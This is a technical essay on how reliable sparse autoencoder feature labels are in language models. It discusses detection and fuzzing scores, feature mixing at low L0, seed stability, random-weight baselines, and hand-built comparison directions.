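The detection score for a feature that fires on underscores depends heavily on which inactive snippets the test includes. Suppose the feature fires only in Python, and the test uses 100 activating snippets and 100 random inactive ones, 80 from web pages and 20 from Python files. The label "Python code" fits all the activating snippets and none of the web pages, so it scores 90% even though it doesn't mention underscores. If all the inactive snippets were Python, it would score 50%, no better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

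Detection also can't distinguish the label "an underscore" from "an underscore comes next". The two labels apply to neighbouring tokens, so almost any snippet that fits one fits the other. Fuzzing can separate them because it tests individual tokens.

But fuzzing scores are unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means changing that part hardly affects a feature's score. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first, then for Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

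| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

A feature's detection score changes little when its label is reworded but a lot when new examples are drawn. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier. For Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, one of them code from GitHub. A score averaged over many features can therefore be useful, even though a single feature's score is weak evidence about that feature.

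Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a Python feature should behave differently on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores also differ between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar web text. That reply is weaker for code features, because the Pile includes GitHub files, while C4 excludes every page with a curly bracket.

A label also has to be precise enough that a test could show it is wrong. Neuronpedia labels feature 44444 in an attention autoencoder for layer 5 of GPT-2 Small "bracket and section indicators commonly used in articles or reports". The label, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, doesn't specify whether the brackets are round or square, or whether the feature fires on a bracket or predicts one. A reader could take it to include or exclude the brackets around a Python list.

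The dashboard doesn't help, because it shows no activations in 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 4.7 million tokens). The tokens the feature raises most include "agascar" and "opian". Those it lowers most include "Reuters", "AFP" and "spokesman", which may hint at news reports, but this is weak evidence because layer 5 is far from the output.

Paulo and colleagues score labels that describe a feature's output by amplifying the feature while the model generates text, then measuring how much that text helps a scoring model predict the label. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, on average, than features with high ones. One feature makes the model write about reputation, yet its ordinary label has a detection score of only 0.6. An underscore feature might similarly be easier to recognise from its output than from the varied name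 fragments that activate it.

### Reading a role from the weights

Liu and Deng need no example texts to work out what a feature does. They study residual-stream features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and multiply each feature's weights by the model's own matrices in four ways:

1. The encoder direction times the token embeddings estimates which current tokens activate the feature.
2. The decoder direction times $W_U$ estimates which next tokens it promotes.
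3. The decoder direction times the next layer's query matrices estimates how the feature changes where its position attends.
4. The decoder direction times the next layer's key matrices estimates how much attention the feature attracts to its position.

In one study, a feature counts as acting on a coherent set of tokens if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. For next-token effects, an average of 24% of features met all three criteria in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B.

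These shares depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. In that layer, an eighth of the features would pass if the three tests were unrelated, and half would pass if they always agreed. The variation between layers is more informative. In Llama, almost no features pass in the early layers and over half pass in the last. In Gemma, the share is high in the early and late layers and low in the middle ones. Gemma uses the same matrix for embeddings and $W_U$, so some early features may pass because they represent the current token.

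Ablation supports the classification. Liu and Deng removed features that had passed and compared the effect of each removal with that of removing a failed feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Depending on the layer and model, the passing feature had the larger effect on its top token's logit in 88% to 100% of pairs. They also used the query weights to find features that should strongly direct attention in the next layer, a role that can't be identified from a list of promoted tokens. Removing these features changed the attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features.

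Failing the token tests is weak evidence against a label like the one for feature 12200. A feature for variable names would probably fail even if its label were correct, because "self", "width" and "x" have little in common, whereas a feature for underscores could easily pass because "_" and "__" look alike.

The query and key calculations don't apply to layer 1 of GELU-2L, which has no attention layer after it. The input calculation does, if it goes through a head's value matrix, as in the trace of the Python string feature. For feature $i$ and head $k$, it becomes

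$$w_{i,k}^\top W_V^{(k)} e_v$$

for every token $v$ with embedding $e_v$. This would give a rough first indication of whether feature 12200 depends on syntax or on copied names.

### When too few features can be active

An autoencoder can also learn directions that mix several of the model's features, and a mixture can have a plausible label. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this mixing happens when L0, the average number of active features, is too low.

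Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ for "an underscore comes next" and $v$ for "inside a variable name". Of 100 tokens, 60 have both, 20 have only $u$ and 20 have only $v$. The autoencoder has two features but can use only one per token.

| Learned directions | Squared error, both present | Error, only $v$ | Error, only $u$ | Total over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
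| $u$ and $v$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |

The correct directions give six times the error of the mixture, so training favours the mixture. If the autoencoder could use both features at once, the correct directions would have no error and the mixture would still have an error of 10.

A person reading the top snippets for the mixed feature would label it as underscores inside variable names. The label would be accurate for most activations, but the model would be using two separate directions, and removing the feature would disturb both. Feature 4635 is labeled as an underscore in code, particularly in a variable name. A mixture would get this kind of label, but that doesn't show that feature 4635 is a mixture.

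GELU-2L's autoencoder has no fixed limit on active features, but its penalty on activations similarly favors combining two directions into one mixed feature. When both directions are present, the activations of separate features sum to 2, while the mixed feature's activation is only 1.41.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a larger simulation with 50 features, with 11 active on average. When L0 was set to 5, an autoencoder with incorrect features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct features. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many features remained correct in the simulation.

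In layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features were most useful for classification when L0 was around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and the one for GELU-2L has an L0 of about 12. The right L0 for a 512-number vector in a two-layer model could be much lower than 200, but no one has measured it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training autoencoders at several values of L0 and measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between feature directions within each one. In simulations, this average is lowest at the correct L0, because mixed features overlap more. On real models, the minimum can be broad, so they consider the measure more useful for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one.

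### Random seeds

If an autoencoder finds the model's real features, training it again from a different random start should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders, with about 33,000 features each, on the same data in the same order. They then paired the features by similarity and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

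Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Shared features had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One feature for "the" and similar words in legal language scored 0.91, although its cosine similarity with its partner was only 0.27. A good label score therefore doesn't show that a feature would reappear.

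Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Autoencoders with an ordinary activation penalty, like GELU-2L's, were more consistent across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With about the same number of active features, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% unstable under the ordinary penalty, compared with 52% and 10% under TopK. However, the ordinary penalty gave worse reconstructions, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

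The unstable features in the main TopK experiment tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and parts of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Labels for underscores and punctuation in code also describe surface patterns, which is a reason to check them with another seed. Removing unstable features affected reconstruction and next-token loss much less than removing stable ones.

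Together, the unstable features still covered much the same directions in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each autoencoder divided that shared space differently. In a simulation, this happened when many true features lay in a space with few dimensions. Attention outputs also vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so attention features might be especially prone to this.

Stability alone doesn't show that a feature is correct. In the underscore example, every run would have the same reason to learn the mixture.

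### Random models and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, which can't have learned anything about language. For Pythia-6.9B, fuzzing scores for the trained model and its random copies overlapped. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell close to chance.

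A random network can still produce features that are easy to label, because the same token always enters it as the same vector, so a feature can respond to "_" without the model having learned what an underscore does. Features in the random copies mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

The scores distinguished trained models from random ones better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Label scores might therefore be more informative for GELU-2L than for Pythia-6.9B. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't show that the autoencoders found learned computation, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

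Gerasimov and colleagues partly address this problem. When they repeated their seed test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the labels could still score highly. Tests of the model's predictions also help. A random model already predicts the next token very badly, so removing a feature from it couldn't produce the result for "board", where most of the damage fell on tokens that the label identifies.

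A different control keeps the trained model but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values. In a softer version, the decoder directions could move as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on three measures:

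| Measure | Best baseline results | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The softer baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. Two random directions in a space this large usually have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a learned component of that size can bring the direction much closer to a real feature. Both fully fixed versions were much worse at reconstruction, and with a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. The label test used random inactive snippets, so broad labels may have raised the baselines' scores.

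Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current measures, not rejecting autoencoders. They also created artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, the same 32-to-1 ratio as in GELU-2L's autoencoder. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

In that data, the most frequent 9% of features are active on at least about 2.6% of examples. The three code features in GELU-2L are rarer, firing on only 0.1% to 0.2% of tokens by the earlier estimate. The comparison is loose because the artificial features were independent and the study used other designs. Still, rare features need evidence beyond a good reconstruction.

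### Comparing a feature with one built by hand

Tests on attention heads gave a more favourable result. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the John and Mary prompts with GPT-2 Small. They already knew which facts about a prompt matter, so they built a direction for each fact without an autoencoder. For "Mary is the correct answer", they took a component's average activation on prompts where that is true and subtracted its average on all prompts.

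Researchers tested whether autoencoder features could replace the heads' activations and change one fact at a time. Some newer autoencoders trained on these prompts made these edits about as well as hand-built directions did. Autoencoders trained on general text also contained interpretable features for the task. These results are evidence that autoencoders can find features that attention heads use, but the method requires researchers to know the relevant facts in advance.

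For underscores in GELU-2L, the hand-built direction would be

$$u = \mathbb{E}[z_{\text{cat}} \mid \text{underscore next}] - \mathbb{E}[z_{\text{cat}}]$$

with both averages over Python tokens inside variable names. Restricting the averages in this way removes whatever all such tokens share. If feature 4635 has nearly the same direction as $u$, and removing either one mainly damages underscore predictions, the label no longer depends on the autoencoder alone.

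Makelov and colleagues also use precision and recall to measure how well a label fits a feature. Suppose a feature labeled "just before an underscore" fires on 400 Python tokens, and 300 of them come just before an underscore. If there are 1,000 such tokens in total, the label's precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.30. The label is usually right when the feature fires, but the feature misses most underscores, so a narrower label such as "an underscore in a new name" might fit better. An average detection score would not show this gap between precision and recall.

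### Which tests the small-model labels have passed

A label for a code feature in an attention head should pass the tests in this table. The "board" feature passed the first four, but the three code features of head 1.6 have been tested on only two, and only partly.

| Test | "Board" feature | Three code features |
|---|---|---|
| The label predicts activations on new text, including similar text where the feature should be inactive | Passed, mainly for strong activations | Not reported |
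| Close rival labels fail | Passed for two rivals | Low pass rate on a test for exact induction, with looser copying still possible |
| The source heads and tokens fit the label | Passed | Head 1.6 ablated, source tokens not reported |
| Removing only this feature harms the predictions that the label names | Passed | Not reported, since the ablation removed the whole head |
| The feature reappears with other seeds and values of L0 | Not reported | Not reported |
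| A model with random weights doesn't give the same result | Not reported | Not reported |
| A direction built without the autoencoder agrees | Not reported | Not reported |

The seed and L0 checks would be quick to run on GELU-2L, whose autoencoder took one night to train, but a feature that does nothing but copy could also pass them.
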